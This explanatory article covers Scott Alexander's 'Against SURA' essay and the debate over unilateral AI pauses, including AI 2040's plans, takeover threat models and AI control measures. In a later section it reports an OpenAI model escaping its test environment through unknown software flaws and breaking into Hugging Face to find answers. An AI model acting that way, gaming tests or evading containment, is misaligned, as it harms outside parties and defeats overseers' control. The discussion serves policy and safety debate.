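# Scott Alexander's "Against SURA" and the debate over stopping AI development unilaterally

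## The essay, its author and the terms of the debate

On 31 October 2026 the American blogger Scott Alexander posted *Against SURA* on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have argued about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2009. Alexander coined the term SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that people who take those dangers seriously have only one ethical option. On this view, AI companies must halt development, their employees must resign, and countries must ban or heavily restrict the work, whether or not anyone else does the same. Alexander thinks that people worried about AI should push for a worldwide pause while keeping the most careful companies in a position to do some good if no pause comes. He argues that stopping alone gives up this fallback and adds little or nothing to the chance of a pause.

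The essay takes about 35 minutes to read. A copy of the page saved on 2 November, two days after it was published, shows a LessWrong score of 515 and 237 comments. The score adds up readers' votes, with established members' votes counting for more. Most of the people who answered Alexander at length are also afraid of what the AI companies are building. They disagree with him about what a frightened company or engineer should do when the others won't stop.

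### Alexander and the AI Futures Project

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since January 2021. Both blogs cover medicine, philosophy and politics, and have had a large following among the "rationalists", the loose community that grew up around LessWrong.

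Alexander's essay borrows its plans from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group in Berkeley that he has worked with for some time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 over its approach to safety, founded and runs the group. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how the next few years of AI might go. Alexander had volunteered to turn the team's material into livelier prose, and he is credited as a co-author. He and Kokotajlo presented the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the day it came out.

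The sequel, *AI 2040*, appeared on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's website for the scenario lists six authors, and Alexander is not one of them. In *Introducing Plan A*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten that same month, he explained that the scenario included some of his writing, though less than "AI 2027" had, and that leaving his name off gave him more freedom to discuss it. He added that the post gave only his own opinions and that the project had not endorsed them. *Against SURA* is therefore best read as the view of a close collaborator, not as the project's position.

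Alexander also wrote in the July post that he had been close to despair for a year or two. He expected an uncontrolled race to end in oligarchy or extinction, but he also thought that preventing technological progress had historically been "one of the worst possible bets", and that societies that do it too much become poor and suspicious. He liked the US-Chinese deal in "AI 2040" because it seemed to avoid this choice by slowing AI down while still delivering cures and economic growth.

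### What they are afraid of

Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its developers, or humanity, intend. This is harder than ordinary engineering because programmers train these systems instead of writing them line by line. They adjust hundreds of billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the finished system will try to do in a situation that training didn't cover.

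According to Astral Codex Ten, today's AIs are slightly misaligned, but people can still get useful work out of them. Alexander gives several reasons why misalignment could get worse on the way to superintelligence. AIs will act more autonomously, be better at maintaining a coherent deception, and have more options unlike anything in their training. They may also generalize from that training in strange ways. Overseers can catch and correct a system that is weaker than they are, but a system that outthinks all of them could anticipate the correction.

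A superintelligence that wanted something other than what humans want would have reason to push them aside, even with no malice toward them, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might interfere. That could end in human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this is the expected result of building such a system with anything like current methods. Many people in the debate hold the weaker view that it is a serious possibility. A second fear is that the AI does obey, and the handful of people who command it gain permanent power over everyone else. "AI 2027" predicted one of these two outcomes.

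Race dynamics are the usual explanation for why developers keep building AI that may be so dangerous. Each developer expects the others to continue, so stopping seems to change only who builds it first. Governments reason the same way. When a country considers slowing down, critics quickly respond that its rival, China or the United States, will carry on and gain a strategic advantage.

A developer's lead is the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. A company with a six-month lead could stand still for roughly six months before its nearest rival caught up, if the rival neither sped up nor stole anything. Alexander wants the leading companies to spend those months on alignment, and he cares a good deal about which companies are in the lead. He calls a company, person or country "alignment-pilled" if it takes the risk of misaligned AI seriously. Companies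 can be alignment-pilled to different degrees, and one that takes the risk seriously can still handle it badly.

### Autumn 2026

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) illustrated how fast AI was advancing by contrasting 2024, when people were dealing with chatbots, with 2026, when AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859. American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were ahead of Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and kept the inner workings of their leading models secret. The newest of these models at the start of December was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, a weekly survey of AI news.

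The autumn was tense because of evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research. If that continues, each generation of systems will help build the next one faster. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it accelerates out of control. To track how near this is, the AI Futures Project forecasts when a company will reach a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has reached it when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world.

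In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the project's forecasts had become slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. The team revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They also put the chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

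Their main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) described the study in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It tracked an index that combines many test results into a single score. The score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are.

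METR then made what it called a guess that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. Eighty percent of the 0.9 excess over the old rate is about 0.7, so AI alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. That pace is five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027", a scenario that many readers had thought too fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

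From there the authors estimated the date of the milestone in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, reaches it in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research work already done by AI point to late 2027, and its self-reported productivity gains point to mid-2028. The project's full model gives a median of February 2027 after the authors discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate.

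The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's study or on numbers that Anthropic, a single company, supplied about itself. METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power could not explain the acceleration, but its public report omits the evidence. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers, so the index probably tracks such tasks better than the messier parts of research. The authors warned that they had posted in a hurry and might have made modeling errors, though they doubted that any error would overturn the conclusion.

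Some people who follow the field closely do not expect this. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely, because each new model has needed exponentially more computing power than the one before. METR's finding, published three days later, is evidence against the idea that computing power alone sets the pace, but a doubling of speed is still far short of the sudden takeoff Decker has in mind.

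The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much, and its authors hoped that assumption would prove wrong. They called it incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or at least to "pace" it, meaning slow it on purpose without halting. Ideally, they wrote, the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow. They thought companies were not on course to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that a company that used a misaligned one to build its successors would put everyone in a very bad position.

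People at the AI companies were also discussing restraint publicly. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, had taken up the subject in March. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) treats the ability to hold back capabilities as one of the things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge risk. By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier", which set out what he wanted from legislation and listed steps the company had already taken alone. OpenAI had released a record of how well its base models predict text and suggested that such a measure could help with pacing. None of this amounts to stopping, but once a company's leaders have said that the frontier ought to move more slowly, their staff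 can hardly avoid asking why the company doesn't slow down first.

### The order of the replies

The first long replies to Alexander appeared on 2 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, published *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), in which he defended the rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should have a very good reason not to stop. He also thought that he and Alexander disagreed less in practice than it first appeared. Decker sided with Alexander the same day, in a post sponsored by Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor with AI. He said his views were independent of the sponsor.

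On 3 November Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied on LessWrong with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He objected that Alexander had picked a weak position to argue against, and put forward a pause that one company begins and then ends if the others do not join. His post had a score of 438 and 64 comments in a copy stored on 4 December. The forum's readers voted heavily for both the essay and this rebuttal, so the scores are not much use as a poll of their views.

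The next major reply came nearly four weeks later. METR's study and the new forecasts had come out by then, but Alexander, Mowshowitz, Decker and Irving had all written before either was available. On 28 November Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that a plan to keep the careful companies ahead contradicts the ethics of fair dealing that Alexander had preached in the 2010s. The essay was uncomfortable for Buterin to write because, as he told readers, he had counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager.

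Alexander replied on X on 29 November, judging by the post's ID number. He compared the demand for a unilateral stop to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Ben Pace (2026) quoted that comparison in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, posted on LessWrong on 3 December, and offered others, including a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition's. Pace noted how many people were by then criticizing Alexander at once. He wrote that he did not want to win by volume and would not think it bad form if Alexander did not reply.

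## The AI Futures Project's plans and how Alexander groups them

The plans that Alexander regroups in *Against SURA* come from a flowchart in *AI 2040*. At that point in the story, it is 2028 or 2029, AI has been the biggest issue in an American presidential election, and the winner has to decide what to do about it. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and contrasts it with Plans B, C, D and S. Kokotajlo explained all five in late July 2026 in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The United States keeps racing China under Plans B, C and D, while Plans A and S depend on a deal between the two countries.

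### Where the letters come from

The plan letters were in use nine months before *AI 2040* came out. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, used them in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) to rank responses by how much political will they would take. In his ranking, more political will means more time for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to correct.

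Greenblatt's Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for alignment work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for that work. Plan C needs only the leading company to be willing. It uses its lead of two to nine months to work on alignment, then hands the rest to AIs that it has had to make trustworthy quickly. In Plan D, the company as a whole isn't very interested in safety, but a small team inside it gets a limited share of the computing power and tries to get as much safety research from the AIs as it can. Plan E applies when almost nobody is trying to make AI safe, and the best use of anyone's time is to build political will.

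Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his Plan A and 75 percent under his Plan E. After weighing how likely each situation was against how dangerous it would be, he concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies would matter a great deal. Alexander argued something close to this a year later. Greenblatt's conclusion is compatible with the long recommendation of an international deal he later helped write, because a deal can be the best outcome available and still be so unlikely that additional work does more good elsewhere.

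*AI 2040* keeps Plans A to D in the same order but changes some of the contents. It drops Plan E, adds sabotage to Plan B, and introduces Plan S, which covers a complete shutdown.

### Racing, with or without brakes

The "D" in AI 2040's Plan D stands for "default", or "do nothing". The companies go through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can and put AIs in charge of the data centers. The government joins in because it expects China to do the same, and AIs start designing weapons and running the factories that build them. This plan requires no agreement, but someone has to solve alignment while development continues at full speed, and the AI Futures Project thinks the industry has no remotely adequate plan for that.

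AI 2040's Plan C is "burn the lead". The United States keeps racing but regulates its AI companies and slows them somewhat. The rules can't delay them by more than a few months, because then China would win, which the United States won't accept under this plan. Kokotajlo therefore expects the rules to address only a small part of the problem. For the plan to succeed, there has to be a lead, someone has to be willing to use it up, and a few months have to be enough. In its introduction to *AI 2040*, the project doubts the first two conditions, because it doesn't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead or to slow down voluntarily for safety.

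In AI 2040's Plan B, the United States also tries to hold China back while the leader uses up its lead, possibly by sabotaging Chinese AI projects. If that works, it gives more time than regulation alone could. It also brings the two countries closer to war, which Kokotajlo ranks third among the five dangers of superintelligence, behind loss of control and concentration of power. In his example of how a war might start, American companies have taken Russia's jobs, and Vladimir Putin, who has a large nuclear arsenal, wonders whether an AI will invent a counter to it next month. Sabotage gives a government in that position another reason to act early.

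Any of these three plans can be a president's first choice or a backup in case diplomacy fails. In the short stories the authors wrote for each plan, the United States negotiates with China, but the talks fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance. The plot is invented, so it is evidence of what the authors consider the main obstacle to a deal, not of what China would do. AI 2040's Plan A is largely an attempt to overcome that obstacle.

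### The deal

The turning point in AI 2040's Plan A comes in 2029, when the American and Chinese governments agree not to race recklessly to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on the launch, described the aim as slowing superintelligence enough for the world to be ready, since the researchers don't think people can prevent it permanently.

Under the deal, the two governments ban intelligence explosions and try to keep AI progress at about the pace of the last couple of decades. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models and sell access to them. According to Astral Codex Ten, they work under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator. Other countries with large AI programs or a part in the chip supply chain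 join later.

The companies must also publish nearly everything they do in the data centers where they train AI, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. The project calls this total research transparency. Data centers that serve customers are exempt, so users' conversations with chatbots stay private. Outside scientists could check a company's safety work and build on it, and an executive or official would find it much harder to slip secret loyalties into an AI that an army depends on. Publication would also let competitors catch up. The project wants this because it hopes dozens of companies in many countries will reach the frontier, so that no small group ever controls the world's only superintelligence.

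Since neither government trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Alexander explained the method in July. Only a few companies, among them Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. All of these companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries that one of the two can pressure. Inspectors in the factories would make sure that new chips went only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and investigators could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The owners would then move the chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country could monitor how they were used.

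The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, so someone has to build and test it before politicians need it. The 80,000 Hours summary of the plan estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, which is cheap for an industry of this size.

The hidden 1.5 percent of chips is more worrying than the bill. The project calculates that a secret program running on those chips would need more than a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion, and the whole timetable depends on this estimate. If investigators missed several times as many chips, or if researchers found a way to train dangerous AI with far less computing power, a cheater could reach an intelligence explosion before the honest parties finished their safety work.

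The deal could also collapse. If it held for some years while both countries kept building data centers, they might have ten or even a hundred times the computing power they started with. A new race would then go much faster than the one they had called off, so the deal would have made things worse. To prevent this, the parties agree in advance that if the deal breaks down, all the computing power built since it was signed will be destroyed. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Or each could build its new data centers within its rival's reach, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and, the project hopes, without starting a world war. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

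A threat to destroy machines is easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities. But by 2036 or 2037 in this scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs, and AIs running in those data centers produce most of what people live on. If a president used the switch, China would retaliate and the American economy would collapse. That is a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a reason to doubt that anyone would carry out the threat over a small violation.

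### A fast slowdown and a long pause

As those employment figures suggest, the authors use "slowdown" in an unusual sense. In their scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033. Countries then agree to cap growth at one doubling per year by trading permits for computing power, because unequal growth would upset the balance between them. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise ninefold within a decade. People who have lost their jobs live on a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

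In AI 2040's Plan A, the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities in the mid-2030s. By then AIs are about as good as the best human experts in practically every profession. This is the plan's real pause, and it lasts around five years by the scenario's dates. During that time, huge numbers of these AIs work on aligning their successors. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the story is largely one in which many people have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years.

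Because these AIs may also be misaligned, the plan relies at first on what researchers call control, meaning security measures that should hold even if the AI works against the people running it. The data centers have such narrow connections to the outside that copying an AI's weights, the numbers that make it up, would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the AI does, and paid testers try to break the defenses. Under these conditions, researchers try to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every conceivable situation. They then use those AIs to design systems whose safety they can understand much better, or even prove. If this hasn't worked by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

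In the story it does work. Around 2040 the governments give the final say over things like nuclear weapons to AIs they are very sure of, while humans keep control of ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon after. Alexander says the authors chose this date for narrative reasons. He thinks waiting would be much less risky by then, and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100, people should give them that time.

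### Why the authors would not shut it all down

AI 2040's Plan S stands for "shut it all down". Of the many ways to do this, the scenario's version forbids new AI models but lets people keep using the existing ones and building data centers to run them. Kokotajlo expects much of the public to favor it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Kokotajlo guesses that even with no further progress, the models of mid-2026 would transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

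Alexander set out the case for moving faster than that in July. The main worry is that agreements break down over time. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the pause is going to end anyway, it should achieve something first. A secret project also gets closer to success each year, and better chips and algorithms may eventually allow a university laboratory to train a dangerous AI. Inspectors could then no longer find everyone who might be doing so. Alexander adds a consideration missing from the AI Futures Project's main text: AI might protect people from nuclear war or engineered plagues, so a very long delay could also lead to deaths. He would therefore wait decades, but not centuries.

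The argument from broken treaties applies to both plans. AI 2040's Plan A also needs a treaty to last for eleven years while economies double annually and nearly everyone loses their job. No arms control agreement has been tested under similar conditions. Plan A's treaty may be easier to sustain because each side gets rich by staying in, whereas a ban mostly requires people to give things up.

A stricter shutdown could address advances in technology by closing the advanced chip factories and scrapping their equipment. Governments able to enforce the deal in *AI 2040* might be able to enforce this too. But a hidden stock of chips would then be more useful to its owner, because nobody else would have strong AI to counter the owner's. Whether such a ban would be safer than supervised AI development depends on how fast a small secret program could advance, and estimates of that speed are very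 rough.

### Odds and objections

AI 2040 gives its Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, which carries a risk of about 17 percent with one bullet in six chambers. Together, the two estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. The numbers are guesses, and Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the likelihood of adoption at least once, according to Lawfare, which interviewed him about the scenario. But if they are even roughly right, anyone who wants to reduce the danger has to think hard about what to do without such a deal, which is one reason Alexander wants a fallback.

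Some critics reject the scenario's premise. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose response Mowshowitz included in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Lee doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, and he thinks people on both sides hold their intuitions about this too deeply to discuss them well. If he is right, the deal's elaborate provisions guard against something that won't happen. Alexander replies that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter much either way.

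Others accept the danger but doubt that the politics are realistic. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the story requires American leaders to adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, although politicians don't usually think about AI and China as one problem. The same reader asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The United States has the legal means to take them over, and doing so would be popular with voters who dislike the industry. The scenario doesn't include this possibility. It's a good objection, because a nationalized American project would concentrate power in just the way that the AI Futures Project is trying to avoid. Alexander admits that the story simply assumes that America will be unusually wise. Everyone else in it has to act plausibly, and he thinks China might well sign, because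 it has the same fears and an enforced tie is attractive to a country that is losing.

The demand for total transparency may be the hardest part to get Washington to accept. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, agrees that the public has an interest in knowing how companies train AIs that make more and more decisions. But governments would have to force some of the most powerful companies in the world to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The essay's author expects the world to settle for something more limited, with outside auditors who see what the public doesn't. In *AI 2040*, the shrinking lead is partly intentional, because the plan is meant to let other countries catch up. That answer is consistent, but it won't appeal to an American president who regards the lead as a national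 asset.

Transparency is also hard to reconcile with the promise to make progress reversible. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, observed that nobody can take back secrets once they are out. Governments can destroy a data center, but the paper explaining how to train a better AI with less hardware will still be on the internet. In the scenario, regulators try to limit the damage by steering companies toward improvements that come from bigger training runs, which need chips that inspectors can count. How well this would work depends on how often someone makes a big discovery that needs few chips. When a reader on LessWrong worried that a secret project might build a radically more brain-like AI, someone argued in reply, under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that sudden leaps that work with far less computing power than frontier systems use have been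 rare. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it predates the billions of expert-level AIs that could look for such a leap during the pause.

The plan also requires guards to keep those AIs contained for years. Rodriguez and Kokotajlo discussed an incident in which an OpenAI model, stuck on a difficult hacking test, used previously unknown software flaws to escape from its test environment. It then broke into another company, Hugging Face, where it expected to find the answers. The data centers in *AI 2040* would be far better guarded, and their operators would be under no pressure to hurry. But the model that escaped was well short of a top human expert in every field, and the AIs in the plan would be much stronger. Kokotajlo thinks that people could probably solve alignment if they carried out the plan really well, but all things considered, he expects that they won't solve it in time.

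In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asked critics to write competing scenarios in the same detail. He said no rival proposal had been publicly worked out in nearly as much depth, which makes the others hard to judge because contradictions in an abstract plan can go unnoticed. The point is fair, and most of the objections above were possible only because the scenario is so detailed. But a story with many steps is less likely to come true than a vague one, and readers easily mistake vivid detail for probability. The scenario is therefore more useful for finding where a deal might break than for estimating how likely one is.

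### Two groups in place of five plans

Alexander groups these plans into two categories, using two of the project's letters. His Plan A is "my combination of their Plan A/S/Other" and covers all work for a global pause, hopefully one that lasts for decades. During the pause, people would either prepare for superintelligence, through alignment research or by making humans more intelligent, or find ways to keep the pause going forever. His Plan C combines "Plan B/C+/C/sort of D" and is for a world that hasn't managed a global pause and keeps racing. "Other" and "C+" are not among the five plans in *AI 2040*, but Kokotajlo mentions a range of further deals that would not fit into the flowchart, and "Other" is a natural name for them.

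| AI 2040's plan | Who has to act | What happens to AI development | Time gained | Alexander's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | American and Chinese governments | Supervised progress, then a pause at expert level | About ten years | Plan A |
| S | American and Chinese governments | No new models; existing ones stay in use | Open-ended | Plan A |
| B | US government | Limited slowdown, with sabotage of Chinese AI | A few months, plus whatever sabotage adds | Plan C |
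| C | US government and leading companies | Limited slowdown | A few months | Plan C |
| D | Nobody | Race at full speed | None | "Sort of" Plan C |

The grouping suits an essay about what to do if rivals won't stop, because only the plans in the first group need China's agreement. But it also hides some large disagreements.

AI 2040's Plan S can fairly be called a decades-long pause. Plan A involves training ever stronger AIs through the early 2030s, filling data centers with artificial geniuses, and building superintelligence by 2040 if all goes well. Someone who wants a shutdown could think Plan A would still kill everyone, only more slowly. In July, Alexander liked Plan A because it kept technology moving, but in October he grouped it under "pause" with Plan S, which comes closest to stopping technology. Supporters of the two plans can campaign together for a treaty, at least until they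 have to decide its terms.

In the other group, AI 2040's Plan B needs a fairly aggressive government. A company can decide by itself to spend six months on safety, but it can't run the campaign of sabotage against China that Plan B involves. AI 2040's Plan C, as Kokotajlo describes it, also involves the government, which slows American companies by regulation and worries about China catching up. Alexander's version of Plan C doesn't need the government. The companies that take alignment seriously agree among themselves to pause, and they resume when the nearest company that doesn't take it seriously is about to overtake them. That company might be Chinese or American. Regulation would slow careless American companies too, so without it the careful ones would have at most as much time as they would with it, and they may have much less.

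The "sort of" in front of D makes more sense with Greenblatt's Plan D in mind. Nobody uses up a lead in AI 2040's Plan D. But in Greenblatt's, a few people inside the company still have some computing power and a chance to make things go better, which is much the same kind of hope as in Alexander's Plan C, with fewer resources.

The two categories are also in tension. Alexander says his Plan C works better the further ahead the careful companies are, whereas AI 2040's Plan A is designed to eliminate such leads by making everyone publish their research. A company preparing for the fallback has reason to guard its secrets and move quickly, which makes it harder to persuade its competitors, or China, that it would welcome a deal requiring it to share its research and slow down. How far people can pursue both at once depends partly on whether the careful companies would have to give up their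 lead when a treaty is signed or before anyone else has agreed to anything.

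## Alexander's argument against stopping unilaterally

Alexander accepts that the careful companies might lose their lead under a treaty, but he objects to their giving it up before there is one, while everyone else is still racing. Most of *Against SURA* depends on this difference in timing, because if a company gives up its lead early and no treaty follows, that lead can't help anyone.

### How the fallback lost favor

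Alexander says that people who worried about AI had little hope of a global pause until about 2023, so they expected a race and prepared for one. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the public an idea of what was coming, and a pause began to look more achievable. The community then put more of its effort into politics, which Alexander thinks was right. He thinks pushing for a pause while keeping the fallback ready was the natural strategy in both periods.

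Alexander thinks the correction has gone too far. Newcomers either have never heard of the fallback or suspect that people who want faster AI invented it as a distraction. Older members scorn it and talk as if somebody refuted it long ago. He worries most that some people would ruin the fallback to improve the odds of a pause only slightly, or not at all.

A strategy's age doesn't make it right, and this one became popular when a pause looked hopeless. A backup is less useful when a pause is more likely. But even the AI Futures Project's most hopeful estimate is a 20% chance of its deal or something like it. If that doesn't happen, people will need another plan.

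### What SURA demands

Alexander uses "SURA" for several related ideas that he thinks amount to one position. His definition includes having no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. He sets out the position as a three-plank platform, which Mowshowitz quotes in full.

- An AI company that takes alignment seriously has a moral duty to stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it.
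- Employees of such companies who take alignment seriously should quit. This applies to people who work on alignment as well as to those who make the models more capable, and it applies even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban AI progress or heavily restrict it, even if it expects other countries to keep racing. Alexander's example is a future United States that has come to fear misaligned AI while China races on.

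Alexander objects mainly to the word "regardless", which appears in each plank. He does not object to a company stopping because its rivals have agreed to stop too, and he does not defend every job at an AI company. An engineer who resigns because her employer is more reckless than its competitors is not following the second plank, which would require her to leave even the best AI company.

Alexander wrote the platform based on his interpretation of what others have been saying. Its lack of a plan makes SURA easier to attack, and Irving objects that stronger proposals for a unilateral pause do include one. Someone could also accept one plank and reject another. They might think it wrong to train ever stronger models but still want alignment researchers to stay, or they might want an American ban because it would bind careless American companies as well as careful ones.

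It isn't clear how many people hold the whole position. Mowshowitz reads Alexander as claiming that there is currently a consensus for SURA among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and rationalists. Mowshowitz replies that there is no consensus for focusing exclusively on a pause. That doesn't quite contradict the claim, because someone can spend all their time campaigning for a treaty without asking any company to stop before it is signed, which neglects the fallback but doesn't damage it.

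Other evidence counts against a consensus. Ten days after Alexander's essay, Katja Grace, a researcher who has run large surveys of AI experts, wrote that she kept disagreeing with people around her about stopping AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she says the sophisticated position in her circles is to worry greatly about over-regulation, but she thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. People also tell her that a society that stopped AI might never start again. She compares this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

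Alexander and Grace write for the same forum, and each feels surrounded by people with the opposite worry. They may know different people. Their impressions are poor evidence about a community of many thousands, and a survey that asked about each plank separately would be much better.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI. The statement acknowledges that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to resist that pressure by stopping first, and its signatories were still working at the companies when they signed. AI company employees aren't a fair sample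 of rationalists and effective altruists, and people who had already quit in protest couldn't sign as employees. Still, SURA is not the consensus among the people its second plank addresses.

The claim of a consensus affects the tone of Alexander's argument more than its substance. The fallback could suffer as much as he fears even if only a few hundred people held the view, as long as they included the staff who would otherwise run the alignment teams at the leading companies. If everyone on LessWrong held it but nobody at a company listened, not much would change.

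### Racing to the brink and waiting there

In Alexander's fallback plan, one or more careful companies are close to building superintelligence and ahead of everyone else. They pause, together if there are several, for as long as their lead lasts and spend the time on alignment research. Just before the nearest careless company overtakes them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

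Alexander compares two cases. In the first, one careful company is six months ahead of everyone else. It doesn't need to negotiate with anyone, so it only has to be willing to stop and to judge correctly how long it can wait. In the second, two careful companies share a two-month lead. Neither can safely wait alone, because the other might continue and pull ahead, so they need an agreement that each trusts the other to keep. They have a third of the time, and they must use some of it to negotiate unless they have already settled the terms.

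The size of a company's lead depends on which rivals it considers careful. Suppose the leading company is two weeks ahead of a second company and six months ahead of a third. If it trusts the second company to join a pause, the two can pause for about six months; otherwise, it has two weeks. The second company may consider the first careless, since people tend to think that they are the responsible ones. In the worst case, two companies that both fear misaligned AI race each other to the end because each considers the other careless.

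The companies wait until the brink because they want to do the research with the strongest AIs available. A company that stopped for its six months now would have only today's models to help with the research and to experiment on. At the brink, it could set a very large number of nearly superhuman AIs to work on alignment, and what it learned from studying them would be more likely to apply to the next system. But nobody would yet be sure that those AIs were trustworthy, so the company could be relying on a misaligned AI to tell it whether the next system was aligned.

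The end of the pause is also awkward, because under this plan the rival's progress sets the release date, whether or not the research has gone well. The careful company won't know exactly when it will lose its lead, so it has to leave a margin for error. A margin of one month would use up a sixth of a six-month lead but half of a two-month lead. When the time is up, the company may still not know whether its system is safe. Decker, who supports Alexander's conclusion, doubts that people will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, since they would have to rely on other AIs to check. The company would then have to choose between releasing a system it has doubts about and letting a rival with fewer doubts go first, and under Alexander's plan, it would release.

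Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right. But he claims it would be hard to think of a better one for a world that can't arrange a global pause in time.

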